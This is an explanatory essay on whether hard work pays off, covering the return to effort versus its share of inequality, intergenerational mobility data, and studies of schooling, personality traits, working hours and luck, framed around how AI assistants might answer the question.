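# What AI systems should say when asked whether effort pays off

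## What it means to say that effort pays off

Whether hard work leads to economic success is an old question in economics, philosophy and everyday politics. People now also put it to AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that reply in written prose. Suppose a user types "Does hard work pay off?" The user may be a student weighing another year of evening classes, or someone who has just argued with a relative about welfare benefits, and the assistant often has no way to tell. The wording makes this harder, because it covers at least five different claims:

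1. If a person works harder, that person's own prospects improve.
2. Differences in effort explain most of the differences in income between people.
3. Children of poor parents can rise.
4. Most people end up earning more than their parents did.
5. People who succeed deserve what they have.

Accepting one of these claims leaves most of the others open. The claim about deserving is moral, but the rest are factual, and good enough records and experiments could settle them once someone had defined words like "can" and "rise".

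### One person's effort and everyone's

The claim about a person's own prospects concerns the return to effort, which is how much better the same person's expected outcome would be if they worked more hours and nothing else changed. This is roughly what the student needs to know. "Expected" means averaged over the good and bad luck that might follow, so a person can still fail even when the return is real.

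The relatives arguing about welfare are closer to discussing a different quantity, the share of variation. This is how much one factor, such as effort or family background, accounts for the differences in outcomes across a whole population.

In political arguments, people easily confuse the claim that rich people worked hard with the claim that people who work hard get rich. In *Success and Luck*, the economist Robert Frank writes that conservatives are correct that people who amass great fortunes are almost always talented and hardworking, and that liberals are correct that countless other talented, hardworking people never earn much. Both can be true because the first claim is only about people who got rich, while the second is about everyone who is talented and works hard.

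In the United States, the right tends to stress that effort brings rewards, and often adds that effort explains who is rich and who is poor. The left tends to deny the second claim. The political scientist Elizabeth Suhay, interviewed by Sides (2026) in *Is the American dream still alive?*, describes optimists who attribute success to work ethic and sceptics who point to structural barriers, such as discrimination or a lack of good jobs nearby. She says the sceptics do not accept that people on low incomes work less hard than others. Their view is about how much effort differs between people, so someone can hold it and still believe that extra effort pays.

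### Two kinds of mobility

"Children of poor parents can rise" is a claim about relative mobility, which is how far a child's rank in the income distribution differs from the parents' rank. "Most people out-earn their parents" is a claim about absolute mobility. Chetty and colleagues' *The Fading American Dream* defines absolute mobility as "the fraction of children who earn more than their parents", and the comparison has to allow for inflation. Kenworthy's *Types of mobility* gives an example of each. A woman who earns $60,000 has moved up in absolute terms if her parents had the equivalent of $50,000 at the same stage of life. A man at the 75th percentile, who earns more than three quarters of people, has moved up in relative terms if his parents were at the 50th.

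Absolute and relative mobility can each occur without the other. If every family's income doubled from one generation to the next and every child kept their parents' place in the ranking, absolute mobility would be complete but there would be no relative mobility. Relative mobility is also zero-sum, because one person can move up a ranking only if someone else moves down.

People disagree about whether relative or absolute mobility matters more. The Brookings Institution's *Mobility* argues that relative mobility is the key to equal opportunity, because few people would be content to be richer than their parents if they were stuck on the same rung of the ladder. The economist Michael Strain, in *America Is an Upwardly Mobile Society*, replies in effect that supporting upward relative mobility means supporting downward mobility too, and that nobody knows how much would be right. More absolute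 mobility, by contrast, is always better, and it doesn't require anyone to lose.

Defenders of the American economy tend to cite absolute mobility and its critics relative mobility, but there are exceptions. Demos, a progressive think tank, also calls absolute mobility "the big question". It imagines a society in which every child has an equal chance of landing in any fifth of the income distribution, but incomes are so unequal that no one would want to live there. Demos differs from Strain in blaming rising inequality for holding absolute mobility back. The Brookings piece takes its definitions, and some of its concern about relative mobility, from Scott Winship, who was then at the conservative Manhattan Institute. An assistant that inferred a user's politics from the measure they asked about could easily guess wrong.

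Even the phrase "American Dream" doesn't clarify what it means for effort to pay off. In *Defending the Dream*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that liberals and conservatives use the phrase to mean different things.

### Desert and luck

In philosophy, desert is the moral claim that a person ought to have what they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* divides such a claim into the person who deserves, the thing deserved and the basis for deserving it. It also separates desert from entitlement, which depends on the rules in force. For example, if a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor, kind one, the vicious grandchild is entitled to the money, but most people would say he does not deserve it.

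Most of the difficulty is in deciding what makes someone deserve their pay. Suppose an employee works hard, produces a lot, is loyal and has a sick family to support. Colleagues may all agree that this employee deserves a raise and still disagree about why. If contribution is the proper basis for pay, a surgeon may deserve a high salary for the lives saved, however few hours the work took. Evidence that effort explains little of inequality, or nearly all of it, therefore can't show whether high earners deserve their pay unless effort is the right basis.

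Luck, meaning influences on an outcome that the person neither chose nor controls, complicates this further. The Fairness Foundation distinguishes the circumstances into which people are born from the random events that befall them later, such as launching a business just before a boom or a depression. This distinction is useful because researchers can often measure family background but can seldom measure random events. Luck may also affect effort itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* points out, children who grow up in a stimulating environment may become more motivated than they would have been in a duller one, and children rarely choose where they grow up.

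The philosopher John Rawls argued that nobody deserves their starting position in life, because family is the result of a social lottery and talent the result of a natural one, and nobody can merit the result of a lottery. Robert Nozick, a libertarian, answered that people may still be entitled to what luck has brought them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) illustrates the dispute with a race in which blonde runners get a ten-second head start and a blonde narrowly wins. Someone who cares about desert would give the medal to the brunette, who ran faster, while a libertarian would give it to the blonde, provided that all the runners freely accepted the rules. People can disagree in this way even if they accept the same income figures. The right is more willing than the left to say that successful people deserve their success, but libertarians on the right don't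 need that claim.

### A worked example

The gap between the return to effort and the share of variation is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration and describe no real country. Suppose that

log income = 0.10 × effort + 0.30 × background + 0.45 × everything else

where "everything else" includes luck. Each factor has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The three factors are independent, so that knowing a person's background, for instance, gives no clue to that person's effort. The logarithm makes the effects proportional: each step up in effort raises income by the same percentage, whatever the starting point.

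If someone moves from one standard deviation below average effort to one above, their log income rises by 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so their income rises by about 22% (e^0.20 ≈ 1.22). If someone who is average in every respect earns $40,000, this is a rise from about $36,200 to about $44,200.

The arithmetic is different for the share of variation. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely log incomes are spread. The variances of independent factors add up, so each factor contributes the square of its coefficient, and the total is 0.3025.

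| Factor | Coefficient | Contribution to variance | Share of variation | Income gain from one standard deviation below average to one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.10 | 0.0100 | about 3% | 22% |
| Background | 0.30 | 0.0900 | about 30% | 82% |
| Everything else | 0.45 | 0.2025 | about 67% | 146% |

"Effort pays" and "effort explains little of inequality" are then both true, largely because a factor's share of inequality depends on the square of its coefficient. Background has three times the coefficient of effort and so nine times the share. A hard worker from a poor background (one standard deviation above average in effort, one below in background, average otherwise) earns about $32,700, while a slacker from a rich background earns about $48,900. Yet the slacker would earn 22% more by working as hard as the other, and the hard worker would earn less by easing off.

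People find this counterintuitive even when they know the statistics. Abelson (1985) calculated in *A Variance Explanation Paradox* that differences in batting skill account for about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. When Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%. Skill still matters because small advantages accumulate over the hundreds of turns at bat in a season.

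Something similar can happen with income. Suppose the equation describes one year, and "everything else" varies independently from year to year while each person's effort and background stay the same. Averaged over ten years, much of the yearly noise cancels out, and effort's share of the variation in log income rises from 3% to about 8%. Background's share also rises, to about 75%, because averaging increases the share of any factor that stays constant over the years.

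The share of variation that effort explains also depends on how much people's effort differs. If everyone worked equally hard, effort would account for none of the variation, but an extra hour would pay the same as before. If people's effort were twice as spread out, its share would be about 12%, again with no change in what extra work brings. Suhay's sceptics, who think the poor work as hard as anyone, are in effect saying that effort varies little, or at least that it is not correlated with income.

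Even if effort accounted for a large share of performance, it would not determine who wins. Frank imagines a contest with thousands of entrants in which talent and effort account for 98% of performance and luck for 2%. In a thousand simulated runs, only a small minority of winners had the highest combined talent and effort. With so many entrants near the top, someone almost as good but much luckier usually wins.

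The example simplifies in two ways that matter for reading real research. First, "everything else" includes talent, health, choice of occupation and errors in the data as well as luck, so the 67% is not the share due to luck alone. Second, the example assumes that effort and background are independent. If people from better-off backgrounds also worked harder, with a correlation of 0.5, about 9% of the variation would come from the two factors moving together. That is three times effort's own contribution, and it can't be divided between the two factors by arithmetic. Whether to credit it to the worker or to the parents is partly the same question that philosophers ask about effort and luck.

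If all three factors follow bell curves, a child whose background is one standard deviation below average has about a 26% chance of reaching the top half of earners, against 74% for a child one standard deviation above. So it is true here both that children of the poor can rise and that the odds are heavily against them. Absolute mobility depends on economic growth since the parents' day, which the equation leaves out. Growth that raised everyone's income by the same percentage would let more children out-earn their parents without changing any figure in the table. The equation also leaves out whether people deserve what they earn.

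### When an accurate answer still misleads

Suppose the invented figures were real and an assistant had them. It could reply, "Yes, working much harder raises your income by about a fifth," or "Not much, since effort accounts for about 3% of the differences in income." Neither answer would be false, but the relative who opposes welfare may take the first as proof that the poor are lazy, and the student may read the second and drop the evening classes, which would be a mistake given these figures.

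An assistant that chooses one of the two sentences because of where it will lead the reader is steering, which means moving a reader towards a conclusion by selection, framing or emphasis beyond what the evidence supports. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims. An assistant can also steer without an agenda, by answering the first version of the question it comes up with. Giving both figures is better, though a reader in a hurry may stop after the first.

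Suhay explains to Sides that people who think others fall behind through no fault of their own conclude that the nation should help, while people who think the poor are responsible for their position conclude that government can or should do little. An answer that covers only one of the five claims can therefore favor one party even if everything in it is true.

Telling people the truth about luck might do harm. Frank suggests that denying luck's importance may be "perversely adaptive", because people find it hard to summon effort for distant or uncertain rewards, and dwelling on luck reminds them of that uncertainty. Some theorists go further and hold that a shared belief in the rewards of effort helps keep societies stable. If they are right, an assistant that accurately describes luck's role to a very large number of people might weaken a useful belief. But Frank also sees harm in denying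 luck, because successful people who deny theirs become less willing to pay for the public investments, such as schools, that made their success possible.

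## What income records show about family background and mobility

The worked example used invented figures, but real figures exist for family background. Tax offices and statistical agencies hold income records on whole populations, and researchers can match the children in those records to their parents. No country keeps a comparable record of effort, so the evidence in this section bears mainly on two of the five claims: that children of poor parents can rise, and that most people earn more than their parents.

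### From tax returns to a single number

In *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?* (2014), Chetty, Hendren and colleagues used US tax returns to match about 95% of children born between 1980 and 1991 to the adults who first claimed them as dependents. Their main estimates cover about 10 million children born from 1980 to 1982. They averaged the parents' household income over five years when the children were in their mid to late teens, and the children's own household income over 2011 and 2012, when they were about 30.

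Estimates of mobility depend on how many years of parental income are used and how old the children are when their income is measured. A single year is a noisy measure of what a family usually earns, and the noise makes parents' and children's incomes look less alike than they are. People who will eventually earn a lot often earn relatively little when they are young, so a comparison at 22 would make a society look more mobile than it is. The estimate stabilized once the children reached about 30, and using more than five years of parental income barely changed it.

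The usual summary of relative mobility is now the rank-rank slope. Researchers sort the parents by income and give each a percentile rank from 0 to 100. They rank the children in the same way against others born in the same year, then fit a straight line relating the two sets of ranks. For the United States, the line is

child's expected rank = 50 + 0.341 × (parents' rank − 50)

Children whose parents are at the 25th income percentile reach about rank 41.5 on average, and those whose parents are at the 75th reach about 58.5. A gap of 50 ranks between parents therefore shrinks to about 17 between their children, which is a slope of about 0.34. A slope of 0 would mean that the parents' rank doesn't predict the child's, and a slope of 1 would mean that the whole gap persists.

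When both variables are ranks, the slope equals the correlation, and its square is the share of variation in children's ranks that parents' income rank accounts for. Since 0.341² is about 0.12, that share is about 12%. The other 88% can't all be credited to effort, because it also includes luck, talent and every part of family background that parents' income misses. Nor is 12% negligible, since on the same regression line a child from the 90th percentile can expect to finish 27 ranks above a child from the 10th.

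Economists used to rely on a different measure, the percentage rise in a child's income that goes with a 1% rise in the parents' income. The estimate depends heavily on how children with no income are treated. Chetty and colleagues got 0.344 when they dropped these children, 0.413 when they counted them as earning $1,000 and 0.618 when they counted them as earning $1. Ranks avoid the problem because a child with no income takes a low rank.

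Newer data give nearly the same slope. Binder, Risch and Voorheis (2026), in *Lands of Opportunity*, linked census forms, tax returns and property records for more than 3.4 million parent-child pairs, and measured the children's incomes around 2020, when most were close to 40. They report a national slope of 0.35 for total income, 0.29 for income from work alone and 0.43 for housing wealth, so how much family background matters depends on how success is measured.

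### The chances of moving between fifths

The other common measure is a table of chances. Researchers divide parents and children into five equal groups by income and count how many children from each group end up in each of the others. These are the American figures from Chetty and colleagues for children born from 1980 to 1982:

| Parents' fifth | Child in poorest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest fifth |
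|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 33.7% | 28.0% | 18.4% | 12.3% | 7.5% |
| Middle | 17.8% | 19.8% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 18.3% |
| Richest | 10.9% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 23.6% | 36.5% |

If parents' income made no difference, 20% of children from each fifth of the income distribution would end up in each fifth as adults. Children from the middle fifth come close to that. Children from the richest fifth are almost five times as likely as those from the poorest to end up in the richest fifth, though two thirds of children from the poorest fifth move to a higher one.

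Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018), in *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*, collected mobility rates for five countries to compare them with people's guesses. Their American figure covers three more birth years than the one above, so it differs slightly.

| Country | From poorest fifth to richest | Stay in poorest fifth | Children covered | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
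| United States | 7.8% | 33.1% | Born 1980–85 | Tax records, household income |
| United Kingdom | 11.4% | 30.6% | Men born in one week of 1970 | Survey of 2,806 sons and their fathers |
| France | 11.2% | 29.2% | People in national surveys of 1977, 1985 and 2003 | Income inferred from education, occupation, birth year and region |
| Italy | 10.4% | 27.3% | Aged 37 or older in 2011–12 | Tax records |
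| Sweden | 11.1% | 26.7% | Men born in 1962 | Official register, earnings of fathers and sons |

A poor child's chance of reaching the top is about 8% in the United States and 10 to 11% in the other four countries. The differences among those four are too small to rank them, because the researchers used such different measures. The British and Swedish figures leave out daughters, and the American figure includes a spouse's income while the Swedish one does not. The French surveys did not collect income data, so researchers had to infer income, which can exaggerate how much it persists across generations. Using Swedish data, Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, got an estimate of persistence 25% too high when they predicted parents' income from occupation, and one twice the correct figure when they used region.

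The mobility gap between the United States and Europe is probably real. Danish researchers built a sample to match the American one as closely as they could, and Chetty and colleagues report that 11.7% of the poor Danish children in it reached the richest fifth, with a slope of 0.180. But these ranks compare children only with others in their own country. A poor Danish child has a better chance of overtaking other Danes than a poor American child has of overtaking other Americans, but the ranks don't show which child ends up with more money.

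### Places and groups

Mobility varies widely within the United States. Chetty and colleagues grouped children by where they lived at 16, whether or not they later moved away. The chance of rising from the poorest fifth of the country to the richest fifth was 4.4% for children from Charlotte, North Carolina, 10.8% for those from Salt Lake City and 12.9% for those from San Jose, California. Some American areas have as much relative mobility as Denmark or Canada, while others have less than any developed country with data.

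Areas with higher income mobility tended to have less residential segregation, less income inequality, better primary schools, stronger community ties and fewer single parents. Chetty and colleagues warn against treating these traits as causes, since the areas also differ in ways that nobody measured. Part of the variation in mobility could reflect which families live where. But Chetty and Hendren later studied families who moved when their children were at different ages, and concluded that the places themselves caused a substantial part of that variation.

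The differences also change over time. *Changing Opportunity* (Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues, 2024) used data on 57 million children to compare people born in 1978 with people born in 1992. Among white children, earnings rose for those from high-income families and fell for those from low-income families, which widened the gap by 30%. Black children's earnings rose at every level of parental income, and the gap between white and Black children from low-income families shrank by 30%. *Changing Opportunity* links these shifts to whether the parents in a child's community had jobs. Children did better where parental employment was rising, and the effect was larger for those who moved to such places when younger.

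These changes complicate the argument over whether relative mobility has fallen. In earlier work, Chetty and colleagues found that the national link between parents' and children's incomes had not changed significantly for people born since the early 1970s. The economists Jonathan Davis and Bhashkar Mazumder, using older surveys, found that mobility fell between people born around 1950 and those born around 1960. Both findings can be right, because the tax data start too late to cover the earlier period. The national average can also stay steady while mobility changes a lot within groups. If poor white children lose ground while poor Black children gain it, the two changes can partly cancel out, and saying that mobility hasn't changed would describe neither group well.

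### Whether children still out-earn their parents

Absolute mobility has clearly fallen. According to *The Fading American Dream*, about 90% of Americans born in 1940 had a higher household income at 30 than their parents had at the same age, after inflation, compared with about 50% of those born in the 1980s. Comparing sons' earnings with their fathers' gives an even steeper fall, from 95% for those born in 1940 to 41% for those born in 1984.

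People who agree with Strain that America is an upwardly mobile society can object to the 50% figure on several grounds. The main estimate adjusts for inflation with the Consumer Price Index, which many economists think overstates the rise in prices. Overstating it by half a percentage point a year for 30 years would make the parents look about 16% richer than they were. Households have also become smaller, so the same income supports fewer people. More people now study into their twenties, which makes 30 an early age to judge their income. Pre-tax income also leaves out much of what people pay in taxes and receive in government benefits.

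Chetty and colleagues reran the analysis with other price indices, with taxes and transfers, at later ages and with an adjustment for household size, and report that their findings held. These checks are good evidence that there was a large fall, but they are less decisive about the exact level for recent cohorts. If a correction raised the recent figure to 60%, for example, "half" would become "most", but the fall would still be 30 points.

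Another objection concerns the older cohorts. No tax records link people born in 1940 to their parents, so the researchers combined separate data on each generation's incomes with the pattern of parent and child income ranks found among people born in the early 1980s. That pattern may have been different for the 1940 cohort, but incomes grew so fast after the war that most children would have earned more than their parents under almost any pattern.

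To investigate the cause, the team simulated two alternatives for recent cohorts. Restoring the economic growth of the 1940s and 1950s, but distributing it as unequally as today, would raise absolute mobility only to 62%. Keeping today's total output but distributing it as it was for children born in 1940 would raise absolute mobility to 80%. This supports Demos's view that inequality has held absolute mobility back.

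### Clark's claim that status hardly fades

A slope of about 0.35 seems to imply that family advantage disappears quickly. If each generation passed on 35% of its advantage, grandchildren would keep about 12% of it and great-grandchildren about 4%. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks this badly understates how long advantage lasts. In *What Do We Know So Far about Multigenerational Mobility?*, Solon (2018) quotes Clark's proposed law that families in every society and period pass on 70 to 80% of their status. At 80%, great-grandchildren would keep about half of the original advantage.

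Clark's early evidence came from rare surnames. Few historical records link parents to children, so he tracked the average status of people with each surname over the centuries. But when Chetty and colleagues averaged incomes by surname in American tax data, their results were close to the ordinary parent-child estimates. They suspect that Clark's results partly reflect gaps between ethnic groups because he chose distinctive names. For example, he compared people named Katz, who are mostly Jewish, with people named Washington, who are mostly Black, and the income gap between Black and white Americans has closed very slowly.

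Solon adds that status can fade slowly without a universal law. Grandparents may help to raise children, and discrimination may hold back a whole group for generations. Errors in the data can also make status appear to fade slowly. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 with parents and 0.25 with grandparents, and a fifth of the variation in the data is random error. The measured correlations would be 0.4 and 0.2. Someone who squared the 0.4 to predict the correlation with grandparents would expect 0.16, and would wrongly conclude from the 0.2 that grandparents had an influence of their own.

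In *The inheritance of social status*, Clark (2023) then analysed actual family trees, covering 422,374 people in England born from 1600 to 2022. The correlation between the house values of parents and children was 0.36, much like the American figure for income ranks. If that correlation simply compounded over generations, it would be 0.13 between grandparents and grandchildren, but it was 0.28. Even between fourth cousins it was 0.08. Across several measures of status, the correlation fell by only about a fifth with each further step in the family tree, and Clark found no change in that rate even after the arrival of mass schooling. The pattern matches what genetic inheritance would produce if people married partners very like themselves, though Clark concedes that these data can't prove a genetic cause.

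Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed about both the cause and the trend. Close relatives share wealth as well as genes. Among men born from 1780 to 1859, the kinds of relatives whose fathers had more similar wealth also tended to have more similar occupational status (a correlation of 0.91). Some of the estimates also rested on fewer people than they appeared to. The 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins for that period came from only 1,878 individuals. The correlations between parents and children generally fell over time, which suggests that England did become more mobile. Clark (2025), in *Hereditarian Fallacies?*, replied with further evidence that he argues fits direct genetic inheritance but not cultural transmission.

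Much of the apparent conflict with the tax data may come from confusing how alike relatives' incomes are with how persistent the traits behind those incomes are. Del Pizzo and colleagues imagine a society in which half the variation in income comes from a trait that parents pass on perfectly, and half from luck that they don't pass on at all. The correlation between parents' and children's incomes is then 0.5, and so is the correlation between people's incomes and their great-great-grandparents', because the trait never fades. Real families pass on many things, some far more durable than others, and surname methods give extra weight to the durable ones. Santavirta and Stuhler's *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (2024) found that the results also depend on how much the samples of parents and children overlap.

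The parent-child figures are therefore the relevant ones for someone asking about their own children's prospects. Clark has a stronger case that a family's advantage can outlast three generations, but not that mobility has a universal rate or that genes cause the advantage to persist.

### Separating circumstances from effort

Parents' income is only one part of family background. The economist John Roemer proposed a broader approach, which divides the influences on a person's income into circumstances, which the person can't reasonably be held responsible for, and effort, which they can. Circumstances usually include sex, race, place of birth, and parents' education and occupation.

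A common way to measure inequality of opportunity is to sort people into types that share the same circumstances, replace each person's income with the average for their type, and see how much inequality is left. Suppose half a population has less educated parents and earns $30,000 on average, while the other half earns $50,000, and the standard deviation of all incomes is $25,000. Each type's average is $10,000 from the overall average, so the variance between types is 10,000², or 100 million, while the total variance is 25,000², or 625 million. By this measure, inequality of opportunity makes up 16% of all inequality.

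Such estimates are usually lower bounds, because the remainder includes every circumstance that nobody recorded. Suppose a researcher learns where people grew up and finds that, within each type, the half from cities averages $10,000 more than the half from the countryside. The four averages are then $25,000, $35,000, $45,000 and $55,000, and the share rises to 20%. A finer division can raise the share or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it. Small samples are the main exception to the lower-bound rule. If a type contains only a handful of people, a few lucky ones can raise its average, and the method will count their luck as opportunity. Researchers sometimes label the whole remainder "effort", which is wrong for the same reason as crediting effort with the 88% above.

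Because upbringing shapes effort too, Roemer compares people with others of their own type. If students with educated parents typically study 20 hours a week and students with uneducated parents typically study 10, a student who studies 20 hours is average in the first group and exceptional in the second. Roemer would say the 20-hour student in the second group has tried harder, and treat the difference between the groups' typical hours as a circumstance. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that hard work merits its reward even if a person learned the habit at home.

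In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between effort and background left an overlap of about 9% of the variation. Roemer would count that overlap as circumstance, which gives roughly 36% for background and 3% for effort. Counting it as effort instead quadruples effort's share to 12% and lowers background's to 27%, with the same incomes and behaviour.

### What the records leave out

Tax returns don't show how hard people worked or how hard they studied at school. A slope of 0.34 could arise if rich and poor children worked equally hard but the rich ones had better connections, or if the rich ones worked more. The records therefore can't settle the argument between Suhay's optimists and sceptics about whether people on low incomes try less hard.

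Income is also an imperfect measure of opportunity. Chetty and colleagues point out that children of wealthy parents may choose not to work or to take lower-paying jobs. These choices weaken the measured link between parents' and children's incomes, even though the children had the opportunity to earn more.

The link between parents' income and how their children fare combines many influences. Richer parents can pay for tutors and live near better schools. They also pass on genes and habits, and introduce their children to people who can offer them jobs. The share of American children who attend college is about 67 percentage points higher for those with the richest parents than for those with the poorest, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gap more money would close. To find out, researchers need cases in which one influence changes while the others stay the same, as when a family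 moves to a new neighbourhood and keeps its genes and most of its habits.

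## What experiments and natural experiments show about effort and luck

Governments have sometimes changed one influence on many people's lives at once. They have made teenagers stay at school for an extra year and used lotteries to decide which poor families got help to move. When a law or an accident puts similar people in different situations, economists call it a natural experiment.

The evidence on effort comes from studies of things that resemble it, such as schooling, self-discipline and long hours, because nobody has randomly assigned people to a career of hard work. Luck and circumstance are easier to change from outside than effort is, so studies of them tend to have stronger designs.

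### An extra year of school

People who stay at school longer earn more, but they may also be more able or ambitious, so the gap in earnings doesn't show how much school contributed. A rise in the school leaving age helps to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of these traits. Children born just after the cut-off date get more schooling than those born just before it, whatever their ambitions. Dividing the difference in the groups' later earnings by the difference in their years of schooling gives the return to a year of school.

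Britain raised its school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in April 1947. Devereux and Hart (2009) show in *Forced to be Rich?* that the share of pupils leaving before 15 fell from over 60% of those born in 1932 to about 10% of those born in 1934. The average leaving age rose by about half a year and weekly earnings by only about 1%, which implies a return of about 2% per extra year of school. After trying several versions, they settled on about 3% on average, with no clear gain for women. Employers' payroll records gave 3 to 4% for men and zero for women. Philip Oreopoulos had earlier estimated the return from the same reform at about 15%, but Devereux and Hart could not reproduce this. Working with him, they traced the difference to errors in the computer code, and Oreopoulos published a correction.

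Other reforms seem to have raised earnings more. *Laws, Educational Outcomes, and Returns to Schooling* (2016) used the full 1940 US census to study white men born from 1885 to 1912, and found returns of 6.4 to 7.9% per year of schooling, with the largest gains among low earners. In *Education and Earnings in Europe*, Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera (2026) examined 12 European reforms that did lengthen schooling. Eight produced statistically significant returns, from 4.5% in Norway to 17.7% in Ireland.

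Those eight estimates average 10%, but that figure leaves out the four reforms that showed no clear gain. Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera also give an average of 6.7%, which counts those four as zero. Three of the four estimates were negative, and averaging all 12 actual estimates gives about 4.7%. The average therefore depends heavily on how disappointing results are counted. The negative estimates are very imprecise because those reforms added less than a year of schooling on average, so they are weak evidence that school lowers pay.

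The same problem could affect the whole literature. If journals prefer significant results, a small study will tend to get published only when it finds a large effect. In *The Returns to Education*, Clark and Nielsen (2026) collected 79 estimates from 53 papers on compulsory schooling and related laws. (Clark also studies surnames and family trees.) The average return was 8.2%, but less precise studies reported larger returns, and extending that trend to a perfectly precise study gave about 3%. Nearly a quarter of the estimates were between 0 and 4%, but fewer were below zero than sampling error should have produced. Clark and Nielsen concluded that negative results had gone unpublished and that the true return is between 0 and 3%.

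Crawfurd (2026), in *The Returns to Education: A Comment*, reanalysed Clark and Nielsen's data and got 5 to 6% from most of the standard corrections. Much of the disagreement is about weighting. Clark and Nielsen's trend line gave noisy estimates as much influence as precise ones, and weighting by precision raises its result from about 3% to 6.5%. The 33 most precise estimates average 6.1% without any trend line. One newer correction gave 2.6% in its default form, which also ignores precision. Clark and Nielsen's argument about missing negative results assumes that the estimates should form a bell curve, but returns differ widely between countries and reforms. Crawfurd calculates that about 96% of the variation among the estimates comes from differences between studies rather than sampling error.

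Crawfurd has the stronger case on the average, though with returns this varied, 5 or 6% says little about any one reform.

Schooling is a poor measure of effort. These laws kept reluctant teenagers in classrooms, and a pupil could comply without trying. In Britain, few of those affected stayed until 16, when they could have taken exams for a qualification. An adult who chooses evening classes and earns a certificate might gain more or less than these pupils did.

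### Conscientiousness and grit

Psychologists measure a trait close to a habit of working hard. Conscientiousness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, covers self-discipline, punctuality and organisation. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how well various statements describe them. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022) combined 54 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier studies, covering 554,778 people. Of the five traits, conscientiousness had the strongest link with performance, a correlation of 0.19. Squaring that figure shows that conscientiousness accounts for just under 4% of the variation in performance.

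The figure for performance at work may be inflated. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) concluded that the published correlation was about 30% too high, mainly because small effects had gone unpublished.

The link with pay is weaker still. Vella (2023), in *The Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings*, pooled 52 studies and found that one standard deviation more conscientiousness goes with 1.6% higher earnings, or less after correcting for publication bias. But many of these studies compare people with the same education or occupation, which leaves out any benefit conscientious people get from staying at school longer and entering better jobs. With every study weighted equally, the average gain was nearly 7% in studies that did not adjust for education and under 4% in those that did.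 Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso (2023), in *The Big Five personality traits and earnings*, found that the link persists when researchers adjust for both education and cognitive ability.

It is less clear that conscientiousness causes the higher pay. Some studies in Vella's collection used methods designed to remove the influence of unmeasured differences between people, and the average gain in those studies was zero. Conscientiousness also tends to be slightly higher among people whose parents had more education and better jobs, so Roemer would count part of its effect as circumstance.

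Grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth made famous, combines perseverance with lasting interest in the same goals. *Much Ado About Grit* (Credé, Tynan and Harms, 2017) pooled 88 samples with 66,807 people and found only a moderate correlation with performance, about 0.18, which means grit accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance. It also found that grit overlaps heavily with conscientiousness. Iowa State University (2016), where Credé worked, reported that perseverance alone predicted high-school grades better than the whole grit score did. Perseverance is the part of grit most like effort, so the weak overall result may understate how much persistence helps, at least at school.

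Questionnaires measure how people see themselves, not how hard they worked. Someone with very diligent colleagues may give themselves a low score. Nobody has assigned conscientiousness or grit at random. Growth-mindset trials do use random assignment, but they are designed to change pupils' beliefs about ability.

### Longer hours

Hours of work come closest to effort as defined here, but the evidence on them is the thinnest. Someone paid by the hour earns more by working more, while a salaried worker has to wait for a rise or a promotion. Gicheva (2013), in *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market*, found that among Americans already working more than about 47 hours a week, five extra hours were associated with about one percentage point more wage growth a year. The study found no such link at shorter hours.

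One percentage point a year would add up to about 10% over a decade, but the extra hours may not be the cause. People work late when they expect a promotion, and employers give more work to those they already plan to promote. Cheng and Gu (2022), in *The Test Based on Meta-Analysis*, pooled 45 samples and found that workaholism was associated with better work performance. The link was stronger for contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, than for core tasks. This finding does not show whether employers pay for that kind of effort.

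### The same songs in eight markets

Chance is hard to study because history can't be replayed. A band that becomes famous may have been the best or may have had an early break. The 2006 Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, came close to replaying history. The researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

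Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with the same songs but its own download counts, starting from zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among participants who saw no counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. In a second version, which listed the songs by popularity, downloads were even more unequal and less predictable. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. But the market shares of the best songs were the hardest to predict, because a good song with an early lead could get far more downloads than an equally good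 one.

The luck here arose because popularity led to more popularity. Salganik and colleagues expected this effect to be stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising and press attention add to it. It is probably weaker in jobs such as nursing or plumbing, where one employer's choice has less influence on the next employer's.

### Recessions, housing lotteries and near misses

The year someone graduates is partly luck, because it depends mostly on when they were born, although students can sometimes postpone graduation. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) followed Canadian men who left college between 1976 and 1995. Those who graduated in a typical recession, with unemployment about five percentage points higher, earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten. They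 recovered partly by moving to better-paying employers, and graduates who started with better prospects did so faster.

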